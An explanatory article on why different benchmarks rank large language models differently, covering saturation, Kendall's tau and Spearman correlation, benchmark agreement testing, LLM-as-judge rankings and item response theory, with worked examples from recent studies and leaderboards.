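# How benchmark choice changes the ranking of language models

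## What does a benchmark measure, and how are two rankings compared?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers run it on many large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) and compare the scores. Developers, buyers and governments use the rankings to judge which model is better. The rankings often disagree, and a model that leads on one benchmark can come third or fifth on another. The reasons range from real differences in skill to tests that are too easy to show any difference. Telling these reasons apart requires a few terms, mostly from educational testing, and a measure of how closely two rankings agree.

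### Items, scores and leaderboards

An item is one question or task in a benchmark. In the simplest case a model gets one attempt at each item, a grader marks the answer right or wrong, and the score is the percentage of right answers. A leaderboard is a list of models sorted by score.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) was the dominant general benchmark through 2023, according to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026). It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects, so blind guessing earns about 25%. The leading models now routinely exceed 90%, according to *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), and their developers have largely stopped publishing MMLU scores. Agarwal and Jain (2026) collected published scores in August 2026 for *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian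 Foundation Models* and found no MMLU score for any of the four leading models in their survey. The highest score they found was 90.6%, for Sarvam-105B, from the Indian company Sarvam AI.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a much harder test. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, describes how it was built. Nearly 1,000 subject experts wrote the items. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest call for a short exact answer, which a language model compares with the reference answer. Before submitting an item, contributors had to try it on several of the strongest models of the time, and the organizers rejected it if the models could answer it. About 13,000 items from more than 70,000 attempts passed this filter, and human reviewers cut them down to a public set of 2,500.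 Removing items that models could answer partly explains the low early scores. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% and its o1 model 8.0%. GPT-5, which came out after the benchmark, scored 25.3%.

Scores have since climbed fast. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scores 74.2% on HLE with tools such as web search, according to its product page. The gap between strong and weak models is also far wider on HLE than it could be on MMLU. Sarvam-105B scored 90.6% on MMLU but 11.2% on HLE with tools, where Agarwal and Jain list 64.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

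Two scores on the same benchmark are comparable only if the test conditions match, including whether the model could use tools. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, runs only the exam's 2,158 questions without images. On its *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 5 stood at 54.9% in August 2026, about ten points below the figure with tools.

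Anthropic's page also works as a small leaderboard, since it sets the new model beside two other Anthropic models and one each from OpenAI and Google. Four of its rows, in percent, cover programming (FrontierCode 2.0), operating a computer (OSWorld 2.1), business workflows (AutomationBench) and HLE:

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | OSWorld 2.1 | AutomationBench | HLE with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
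| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 49.1 | 89.3 | 51.4 | 74.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 45.5 | 87.2 | 42.5 | 67.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 42.8 | 79.5 | 41.4 | 57.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 41.1 | 81.5 | 53.9 | no score |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 32.4 | 83.5 | 31.4 | 65.6 |

FrontierCode, OSWorld and AutomationBench each rank the five models in a different order. HLE has scores for only four of the models, and it ranks those four in the same order as OSWorld but not FrontierCode or AutomationBench.

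### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

A benchmark directly measures performance on its own items under its own conditions, and anything broader is an inference. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found that roughly half test something abstract, such as "reasoning", without a clear and uncontested definition of it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) states that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research independently.

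Statisticians make this inference by assuming that each language model has an ability, an unobserved quantity that explains its scores. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates ability from scores together with two properties of the test.

The difficulty of an item or a benchmark is the ability a model needs for an expected score of 50%. In data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, OpenAI's March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition math problems. The same model took both tests, so the gap in scores means that the competition problems are far more difficult for it.

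Discrimination is how sharply the expected score rises with ability near that difficulty. For a whole benchmark, researchers call it the slope. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small improvement in ability raises the score a lot. Single items also differ in discrimination. *FrontierMat* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of materials research problems, checks this by correlating the scores on each problem with the scores on all the other problems. The median correlation was 0.36, so on a typical problem the models that did well elsewhere tended to do better. A negative correlation would mean that models that were weaker overall tended to do better on that problem, which can be a sign of a wrong answer key.

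Two very weak models will both score near zero on a hard test, and two very strong models will both score near 100% on an easy one, even when their abilities differ. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore states that a benchmark can compare models only while they are "in the middle".

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum, or to each other, that it no longer separates them. MMLU is the standard example. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more narrowly, requiring the top models to be both statistically alike and near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models are alike but score lower, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated, because a new kind of model might still score clearly higher.

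They found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. Their index compares the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models with the expected noise. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they compute the noise as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of items. When they used the full number instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, although the order from least to most saturated barely changed. It seems safe to say that many benchmarks have trouble separating the top models, but the figure of nearly half depends on how the noise is computed.

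A benchmark's useful period can be short. The leading models gained 30 percentage points on HLE in one year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced HLE in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Yet the four models with HLE scores on Anthropic's page differ by up to 17 points, so HLE is not saturated as MMLU is.

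### Legacy, current, deprecated and retired models

A current model belongs to the latest generation at the time of a comparison, and a legacy model belongs to an earlier one. In late 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra are current and the GPT-4 of March 2023 is a legacy model. The word refers only to age. (Artificial Analysis also keeps a list of "legacy evaluations", which now includes HLE, but those are benchmarks.)

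A deprecated model still runs but has an announced end date. A retired model no longer answers requests, so nobody outside the developer can give it a new test. Some legacy models are neither deprecated nor retired. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with a copy and enough computing power can keep running it. Retirement matters for comparisons between generations because they need models from both.

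### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings of the same models agree. It works pair by pair. For every pair of models, one checks whether both rankings put the same model ahead. Tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Five models, A to E, form ten pairs. If one benchmark ranks them A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them A, C, B, D, E, the rankings disagree only on the order of B and C. Nine pairs agree and one disagrees, so Kendall's tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1 and a complete reversal gives −1. A tau of 0 means that half the pairs agree and half disagree, as expected on average for two unrelated rankings. If two models tie on a benchmark, their pair counts as neither agreeing nor disagreeing, and a common variant called tau-b adjusts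 the denominator for this.

The share of model pairs that two rankings put in opposite order is (1 − tau)/2. A tau of 0.52 therefore means that about 24% of pairs are in opposite order and 76% are in the same order, not that 52% are in the same order. For 20 models, which form 190 pairs, the better model depends on the benchmark in around 46 pairs.

On Anthropic's page, Claude Fable 5.2 beats the other four models on both FrontierCode and OSWorld, so the two benchmarks agree on those four pairs. Claude Opus 5.5 beats the remaining three models on both, which brings the number of agreeing pairs to seven. The benchmarks disagree on the last three pairs, because FrontierCode ranks GPT-6 Astra first, Gemini 4 Carbon second and Claude Fable 5.1 third among the remaining models, and OSWorld ranks them in the reverse order. So tau = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. With so few models, this is weak evidence that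 the benchmarks agree, since a random order of five models has a 29 in 120 chance of matching the FrontierCode order at least this well.

Many papers report Spearman's correlation instead. It takes each model's rank on the two benchmarks, squares the difference d, and adds up the squares:

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models. A single swap of neighbours among five models gives a rho of 0.9, against a tau of 0.8, so the two numbers are not interchangeable. The squaring also makes Spearman's correlation more sensitive to one model moving a long way. If A drops from first place to last and the others keep their order, four pairs flip, tau is 0.2 and rho is 0. The order C, B, A, E, D also flips four pairs and also has a tau of 0.2, but its rho is 0.5, because no model has moved more than two places. Tau has the plainer meaning of the two, since it converts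 directly into a share of pairs.

### What it can mean that "the ranking changed"

Three different things can lie behind a changed ranking, and tau alone cannot tell them apart.

The order of two models may really reverse from one benchmark to another. GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.1 by 10.4 points on FrontierCode but trails it by 8.4 points on HLE with tools. On a 2,500-question test, chance in the selection of questions moves a score of around 60% by about two points either way, so it is a poor explanation for an 8.4-point gap. The gap must come from the models, their preparation or the test conditions.

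The gaps may also have shrunk until the order is uncertain. On MaScQA, a set of materials-science questions, two of Alibaba's Qwen models score 94.8% and 94.9%. *FrontierMat* separates the same two models by 18.7 points. If the model with 94.8% leads on this harder test, tau counts the pair as being in opposite order; otherwise it counts the pair as agreeing. Neither result means much, because slightly different questions could easily reverse a 0.1-point gap, but tau gives this pair the same weight as a pair 20 points apart.

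One way to check whether a lead could be due to chance is to resample the benchmark's items. This means drawing a new set of the same size at random from those items, with repeats allowed, and ranking the models again, thousands of times. GPT-6 Astra had a firm lead on FrontierMat, where it came first among five general-purpose models in 97% of 10,000 such draws. On Artificial Analysis' HLE leaderboard in August 2026, by contrast, Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 5 by 55.5% to 54.9%, a difference of about 13 items out of 2,158, which is well within what chance would produce. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used statistical tests in their comparisons.

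A model's position may also change because the two rankings include different models. Claude Fable 5.2 is first on HLE with tools and second on AutomationBench, but the only model ahead of it on AutomationBench, Gemini 4 Carbon, has no HLE score on Anthropic's page. Among the four models with scores on both benchmarks, Claude Fable 5.2 is first on both. Comparing positions on two leaderboards is therefore reliable only after removing every model that appears on just one of them.

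Tau depends on which models are compared, even when no score changes. FrontierCode and OSWorld have a tau of 0.4 across the five models, but without the top two, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, tau is −1. If five much weaker models were added to the original five, and both benchmarks ranked them last in the same order, the benchmarks would still disagree on only the same three pairs, now out of 45, and tau would rise to (42 − 3)/45, or about 0.87. Two benchmarks can therefore have a high tau across a wide range of models and still rank the few models a reader is choosing between in opposite orders.

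## How often do benchmarks rank the same models differently?

Benchmarks often disagree, but estimates of how much vary widely. *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (2026) reports an average Kendall's tau of 0.52 across 24 benchmarks and 61 models, which means that two benchmarks put about 24% of model pairs in opposite order on average. Epoch AI found a median Spearman correlation of 0.73 among benchmarks in its database. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks Through Perplexity in the Wild*, which covers 89 benchmarks and 32 models, describes the correlations between benchmarks as "uniformly high". Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie ran nine persuasion tests on the same 15 models for *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026). The eight tests that gave reliable scores had a mean Spearman correlation of only 0.25.

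Some of the variation comes from which correlation measure a study uses. If the scores on two benchmarks roughly follow a joint normal distribution, a Spearman correlation of 0.73 corresponds to a tau of about 0.54, or 23% of pairs in opposite order. Epoch AI's figure therefore indicates about as much disagreement as the tau of 0.52, even though it is a higher number. On the same assumption, the persuasion tests' 0.25 corresponds to a tau of about 0.17, or 42% of pairs in opposite order, so those tests do disagree more. The rest of the variation depends on which benchmarks a study compares and which models it runs.

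### Benchmark agreement testing

Developers of a new benchmark often check it by comparing its ranking of models with that of an established benchmark. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, call this benchmark agreement testing. They collected scores from before February 2024 for over 200 models on more than 40 benchmarks, and examined how much the result of such a test depends on choices that most papers do not explain. They also released software for the test, BenchBench, and presented the work again in 2025 as *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*.

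To test whether two benchmarks agree, developers take the models scored on both and compute either Kendall's tau from the models' ranks or Pearson's correlation from their scores. If the result is above some threshold, they conclude that the benchmarks agree. Perlitz and colleagues required at least five shared models for any comparison.

One study compared seven well-known benchmarks, using 20 randomly chosen models for each of the 21 pairs of benchmarks. The median rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.75, which means that about one in eight pairs of models changed order. The highest was 0.87, between MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, and Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. These two benchmarks ordered about 6% of model pairs differently. The lowest was 0.36, or about 32% of model pairs, between the Arena and Hugging Face's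 Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages several automatically scored tests such as MMLU. A developer who validates a new benchmark against a single established one could therefore get a good or a bad result depending on which one they pick.

The threshold is also a problem. Earlier studies had used 0.7 or 0.8, sometimes applying the same number to different measures. But Pearson's correlation tends to be higher than tau on the same data. Perlitz and colleagues fitted a line to all their pairs of benchmarks:

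Pearson's correlation ≈ 0.86 × tau + 0.21

A tau of 0.70 thus corresponds to a Pearson's correlation of about 0.81, so two benchmarks can meet a threshold of 0.8 on Pearson's correlation but not on tau. Perlitz and colleagues suggest a relative standard instead. They measure how well many other benchmarks agree with the reference, then accept the new benchmark unless its agreement is more than one standard deviation below the average.

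### Why agreement falls among similar models

A simple calculation shows how strongly tau depends on the range of models. Suppose that each model's score on a benchmark is its ability, expressed in score points, plus a part specific to that benchmark. The specific part covers both chance and special skills, and has a standard deviation of 5 points. If ability has a standard deviation of s points across the models, the correlation between the scores on two such benchmarks is

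r = s² / (s² + 5²)

and for normally distributed scores tau follows from it:

tau = (2/π) × arcsin(r)

For a mixed group of weak and strong models with s = 20, tau is 0.78, and the benchmarks rank 11% of pairs in opposite order. For a group of similar models with s = 5, tau is 0.33, and the same benchmarks rank a third of pairs in opposite order. Agreement is lower in the second group only because the differences in ability are no larger than the part of the scores specific to each benchmark.

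Perlitz and colleagues found this effect in real scores. They compared randomly chosen sets of models with sets of neighbours in the ranking, such as the models in places 3 to 7. Average tau was lower for neighbours at every set size, and the gap was widest for the smallest sets. When they sorted the models into tiers, tau was just below 0.5 in the bottom tier, below 0.2 in the middle tier and around 0.3 in the top tier, which means that two benchmarks disagreed on the order of roughly 35% of pairs in the top tier. Benchmarks almost never agreed on the three best models.

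Benchmarks may agree best on the bottom tier because its scores were the most spread out, as the calculation above would predict. The spread does not explain the whole pattern, and Perlitz and colleagues advise against steps such as leaving old models out of all comparisons. The models they tested are all outdated now, so the exact values may not hold for current ones.

### How many models does a comparison need?

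With few models, tau depends heavily on which ones happen to be in the set. For two unrelated rankings of n models without ties, the standard deviation of tau is

√(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)))

If two benchmarks ranked models independently of each other, the standard deviation of Kendall's tau would be 0.41 for 5 models, 0.25 for 10 and 0.16 for 20. The spread is smaller for benchmarks that agree, but in Perlitz and colleagues' data the standard deviation across random sets of models still approached 0.25 for the smallest sets. For the Arena and MT-Bench, tau ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the number of models compared. At 0.65, the two benchmarks order more than one in six pairs of models differently, and at 0.99, one in 200.

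For this reason they ask for at least ten models, preferably more, drawn at random from the full range available. They also recommend combining several suitable benchmarks into one reference ranking and using the relative standard instead of a fixed threshold. Together these steps cut the standard deviation of their test results from 0.31 to 0.10. Better model selection alone cut it to 0.20, the largest reduction from any single step.

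Low agreement between two benchmarks can mean that they measure different things, or that one of them cannot reliably rank the models. Benchmarks can also agree closely without measuring the same skill, because a strong model tends to do well on many unrelated tasks.

### Do benchmarks with the same label agree?

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested the expectation that two benchmarks of "reasoning" would agree better with each other than with a benchmark of "bias". They used 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety, and labeled each by what its developers said it measured, such as knowledge, reasoning, refusal of harmful requests or bias. Then they ran 53 models from 31 model families on every benchmark, instead of collecting published scores.

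Before comparing rankings, the study excluded eight benchmarks whose rankings were considered unreliable. Four counted as saturated because the gap between the best and the median model was less than 5% of the possible score range. (Other studies use more elaborate saturation indices.) The other four had a problem with answer formats.

The researchers found the format problem by comparing their results with those of HELM, an earlier large benchmark project, for three models and 14 benchmarks that both had used. HELM had shown the models worked examples before each question, and Desai and colleagues had not. On four benchmarks that required a free-text answer to match the reference answer exactly, the two projects ranked the three models differently. The models' answers showed why. On a test called Dyck, Llama-2-70B produced no answers that the program could score. The instructions for another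 test, bAbI, were to reply with one word, but 52 of its 1,000 items required a two-step route, such as "west north". Of the 53 models, 47 scored zero on all 52 items.

The average Spearman correlation with HELM was 0.25 on these four benchmarks and 0.74 on the other ten. This difference is partly a result of the selection, since the researchers removed the four for ranking the models differently. There are also only six possible orders for three models. But the unscorable answers are clear evidence that a ranking can reflect how well models follow a format instead of how well they solve the task.

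Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, capability benchmarks with the same label consistently ranked the models in similar orders. The correlations among safety benchmarks labelled refusal, bias or safety detection varied widely and were often close to zero or negative. Two benchmarks for the same safety property can therefore rank models in unrelated or opposite orders.

Desai and colleagues confirmed this using answers to individual items. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one item response model with a single shared ability per language model and another with a separate ability for each benchmark. They hid a fifth of the answers and checked which version predicted them better. Among pairs of benchmarks with the same label, separate abilities improved predictions nearly three times as much for safety benchmarks as for capability benchmarks, although the improvement was small in both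 cases.

They say they do not treat the low correlations as a sign of poor construction. A safety property such as bias may have several parts that are not correlated with each other, and developers may define it in different but equally valid ways. A model could treat men and women alike in hiring decisions and still repeat stereotypes in stories. Benchmarks of these two behaviours could both be sound and rank models differently.

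The agreement among capability benchmarks may partly reflect the wide range of models tested, which had from half a billion to 685 billion parameters. Such a range tends to produce high correlations between any two tests that stronger models do better on, and Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability. Reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with other reasoning benchmarks, and summarization was the only capability that was distinct from the others. The result shows that capability benchmarks agree across a wide range of models, but not that they would agree on a few models of similar strength. The main findings did hold separately for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after it.

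Rankings sometimes depended more on a benchmark's scoring method than on its subject label. Benchmarks in which another language model grades free-text answers mostly formed their own group, and a multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like free-text tests of refusal. In a regression on format and label, sharing a format predicted the similarity of two rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a label (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). The size of the format effect is uncertain because the analysis covered only benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, which were not designed to vary format and subject independently.

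Some benchmarks also seem to be mislabeled. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions such as whether Maria or John is strong, when the text only mentions that they go to the gym together. The right answer is that the question cannot be answered. A model may get this wrong because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

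### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Many evaluations now rely on a language model as a judge that decides which of two answers is better. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 such judges, including leading models of April 2026, on three benchmarks. MT-Bench supplies human experts' preferences between answers, JudgeBench supplies pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench supplies pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. (MT-Bench also serves to rank models by their own answers, as in the comparison with the Arena above. Here it ranks the judges.)

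The score is Cohen's kappa, which corrects a judge's agreement with the reference labels for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A judge that does no better than chance gets 0 and a perfect judge gets 1. The table shows the rank and kappa of five of the judges.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
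| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1st (0.511) | 2nd (0.841) | 1st (0.898) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2nd (0.489) | 1st (0.875) | 4th (0.879) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3rd (0.486) | 13th (0.545) | 12th (0.826) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5th (0.465) | 20th (0.283) | 17th (0.769) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17th (0.430) | 5th (0.715) | 10th (0.834) |

Llama 3.3 70B falls furthest, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. (The paper's discussion gives 19th, but the model ranks 20th by the paper's kappa values, just behind Qwen 3 8B.) MiniMax M2.7 rises almost as far.

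The gap in kappa between the best and worst judges is 60.4 points on JudgeBench, 4.5 times the 13.5-point gap on MT-Bench. On MT-Bench, only 3.5 points separate 5th place from 17th, so small changes in Llama's verdicts could have lowered its rank by many places. On JudgeBench, 43 points separate 5th place from 20th, so Llama's low rank there is much firmer evidence than its high rank on MT-Bench.

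MT-Bench's narrow spread cannot by itself reorder the judges, because compressing the differences seen on JudgeBench would leave the order the same. The order must change either by chance or because the benchmarks reward different things. Norman and colleagues point out that preferring the answers people like is not the same as recognising the correct one. The full set of ranks fits a difference in what the benchmarks reward. The tau is 0.72 between JudgeBench and RewardBench, but only 0.36 between MT-Bench and JudgeBench and 0.33 between MT-Bench and RewardBench, so MT-Bench disagrees with each of the others on about a third of pairs. Even in a group of 21 models, removing just Llama 3.3 70B raises the tau between MT-Bench and JudgeBench from 0.36 to 0.45.

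### What can a comparison of five models show?

Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, had nine models play 14 dialogue games in 30 languages. In one game, a model describes a word without using certain forbidden words. To see how the games relate to established benchmarks, they compared the games' English ranking of five models with four outside rankings. Two of the models were commercial (Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4), and three had published weights (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and Nemotron-3-Ultra). The last column of the table below gives the chance that a random order of five models would agree with the games' ranking at least as well as the outside ranking does.

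| Outside benchmark | Tau | Pairs in the same order | Chance for a random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (human votes) | 0.60 | 8 of 10 | 12% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.40 | 7 of 10 | 24% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.20 | 6 of 10 | 41% |
| BrowseComp (finding information on the web) | 0.00 | 5 of 10 | 59% |

The decline from 0.60 to 0.00 fits the idea that tests agree less the further they are from conversation, but it is weak evidence, because each step down reflects only one pair of models changing order. Even a tau of 0.60 could easily arise by chance, and the probability of a chance result falls below 5% only at 0.80 or more. Hakimov and colleagues call the figures descriptive rather than significant.

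Much of the disagreement comes from Nemotron-3-Ultra, which ranks third in the English games but 91st on LMArena. If it is the lowest of the five models on LMArena, which seems likely, then both pairs that the two rankings order differently include it, and tau would be 1 without it. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly tied in the English games, with scores of 65.6 and 64.8. The researchers ran each language only once, and the models' answers vary randomly, so a second run could reverse the order of these two and change every tau in the table by 0.2.

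Nemotron's low rank on LMArena is evidence that a model can play dialogue games well without being popular with users, and one clear case is enough to support that. But five models are too few to show how well the games and LMArena agree in general, or that the games agree better with LMArena than with GPQA Diamond.

### Why an agreement figure needs its list of models

A model's average score on persuasion tests can hide large differences in its rank from test to test. Dementaviciute and colleagues tested 15 models, from Llama-3.2-3B to Claude Fable 5.1, on nine published tests, which they adapted to use the same simulated listener and judge. Seven models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

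Chance in the selection of items does not explain the disagreement between the tests. When the researchers split each test's items in half and compared the results, eight of the nine tests were reliable enough to allow correlations of at least 0.86 with one another. Refusals explain part of the disagreement, because some models refused certain tasks, mostly those that asked for manipulation, and scored zero on them. Leaving out refused and empty attempts raised the mean Spearman correlation from 0.25 to 0.34, so most of the disagreement remained.

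The average correlation of 0.25 also combines two different groups. The mean was 0.35 among the ten smaller models that the researchers ran on their own machines and 0.00 among the five leading models. The smallest models persuaded poorly on most tests, but the best persuader among the strongest models, which are regulators' main concern, varied from test to test. Five models are again too few for a precise estimate, and even with all 15, the standard error of a single correlation near zero is about 0.27.

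The range of release dates similarly affects Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73, which is based on pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common. One benchmark, METR's Time Horizons, measures the length of tasks AI can complete and covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank models released so far apart in the same order. Another, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024, and Epoch AI notes that benchmarks might well rank some models from so short a period differently. A correlation of 0.73 is therefore weaker evidence of agreement when the models span six years than when they span one.

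Perlitz and colleagues therefore recommend reporting agreement between benchmarks for several group sizes, for instance averaged over groups of 5, 10 and 20 models with neighbouring ranks. Someone screening out weak models can rely on the figure for a wide range of models. The figure for groups of five is more relevant to a choice among the top five, and it will usually be lower.

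## How do difficulty and discrimination limit what a benchmark can rank?

A benchmark can be too easy, too hard or too weakly discriminating to rank a given group of models well, which may explain why two benchmarks disagree. Under item response theory, if a single ability underlies all the scores, differences in difficulty and discrimination can shrink the expected gap between two models almost to nothing, but they cannot reverse it. The weaker model can then come out ahead only by chance, with a probability that is simple to calculate.

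### The item response curve

The standard curve for a single item has two parameters, the item's difficulty and its discrimination, written a. The probability P that a language model answers correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and P is 50%, by the definition of difficulty. P falls towards 0% for weaker models and rises towards 100% for stronger ones. The curve is S-shaped and steepest in the middle, where P rises at a rate of a/4 per unit of ability.

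One of the proof problems in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) has a discrimination of about 2.45. By the formula, a model whose ability is half a unit below the problem's difficulty has a 23% chance of solving it, and a model whose ability is half a unit above has a 77% chance. If the discrimination were 0.5, the chances would be 44% and 56%, and one attempt by each would be weak evidence of which model is stronger.

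The ability scale has no natural zero or unit. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that one can shift or stretch the scale and adjust the item parameters to match without changing any prediction. Many researchers set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. Epoch AI's *Methodology* instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A discrimination of 0.2 is steep on Epoch AI's scale but very shallow on the 0-and-1 scale, so discriminations are comparable only within one scale.

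Multiple-choice items need a third parameter, because a model that knows nothing still gets some of them right. With a guessing floor c, the curve becomes

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − b)))

For a question with four options and blind guessing, the floor c is 0.25. The curve is steepest at b, where P is 62.5%, halfway between the floor and 100%. P reaches 50% slightly lower on the scale. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) gives the slope at b as a(1 − c)/4, so a floor of 0.25 makes the curve a quarter less steep there than it would be with no floor.

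### How much one item reveals about ability

An item is useful for measuring ability if the chance of a right answer changes quickly with ability and the answer itself is not too random. The slope of the two-parameter curve is aP(1 − P), and the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is P(1 − P). Statisticians define the information in an item as the squared slope divided by the variance:

information = (aP(1 − P))² / (P(1 − P)) = a²P(1 − P)

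A question's information about a model's ability is highest where P, the probability of a correct answer, is 50%, which happens when ability equals difficulty. For a question with discrimination a, the information is a²/4 at that point, but only 0.09a² at P = 90% and about 0.01a² at P = 99%.

The information from independent items adds up, and the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. With a hundred items that each have a discrimination of 1, the standard error is therefore 0.2 for a model whose ability matches the items' difficulty, but about 1 for a model that gets 99% of them right. Measuring the second model as precisely as the first would require about 2,500 such items.

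High discrimination helps only when a model's ability is near the item's difficulty. For a model three units above that difficulty, an item with a discrimination of 2 gives less than a quarter as much information as an item with a discrimination of 1, because the model almost never fails the more discriminating item. Guessing also reduces information. When ability equals difficulty, a 0.25 chance of guessing correctly lowers an item's information from 0.25a² to 0.15a², where a is its discrimination, so 100 four-option questions give about as much information as 60 questions with no guessing.

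### Why sharp items can make a shallow benchmark

A benchmark's expected score is the average of its items' curves. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes this score as an average of a model's performance over a particular distribution of difficulties. That distribution affects the slope of the average curve as much as the items' discrimination does.

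Suppose two benchmarks consist of items that all have a discrimination of 2. In one, every item has a difficulty of 0. The other has a fifth of its items at each of the difficulties −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The expected scores are:

| Ability | All items at difficulty 0 | Difficulties from −4 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 88% | 60% |
| 2 | 98% | 70% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 80% |
| 4 | 99.97% | 90% |

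The two benchmarks' items discriminate equally well, but raising ability from 0 to 1 adds 38 points on one and 10 on the other, whose items are spread out in difficulty. The gain is smaller there because, at any given ability, a model is almost certain to pass or almost certain to fail most of the items, and only a few are uncertain.

At an ability of 0, the concentrated benchmark has over four times as much information per item as the spread-out one, but at an ability of 3 the spread-out one has 17 times as much, so neither design is better for every purpose.

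### Why the expected order never reverses

Suppose a single ability drives all scores, and the chance of answering each item correctly rises with that ability. A more able model then has a higher chance than a less able one on every item, whatever the item's difficulty, discrimination or guessing floor. Its expected score is the average of these chances, so it is also higher on every benchmark made of such items. All such benchmarks therefore have the same expected ranking of any set of models, and Kendall's tau between any two of these rankings is 1.

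The proof works for any rising curve, even if some items count more than others towards the score. An easy benchmark might separate A and B by 0.1 points and a well-matched one by 25, but A leads on both. Difficulty and discrimination can therefore make the true order harder to detect, but they can't reverse it.

So if two models swap ranks between benchmarks by more than chance can explain, at least one of the result's assumptions must be wrong.

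The assumption that each model has a single ability fails if one model is better on easy items and the other on hard ones. Suppose model A solves 95% of easy items and 20% of hard items, and model B solves 90% and 30%. On a benchmark with 80% easy items, A leads by 80% to 78%. On one with 20% easy items, B leads by 42% to 35%. The mix of easy and hard items decides the order here only because the two models have different strengths.

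For such cases, Sun and colleagues limit how much the gap between two models can differ from one benchmark to another, without assuming a single ability. They put difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1 and measure how far, on average, items would have to move to turn one benchmark's distribution of difficulties into another's. If the gap between two models changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, their gaps on the two benchmarks differ by at most L times that distance. MATH-500, a set of competition problems, is 0.164 away from an even spread of difficulties. If L is 0.5, a model that leads by more than 8.2 points on an evenly spread benchmark must also have the higher expected score on MATH-500. Of the 25 benchmarks they examined, 10 were at least 0.10 away from an even spread.

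Wrong answer keys break the assumption that every curve rises, because stronger models are more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, find mislabeled items by checking whether each item's results fit a falling curve better than a rising one. Across 114 models and seven benchmarks, 95% of the 200 items their method ranked most suspicious were mislabeled.

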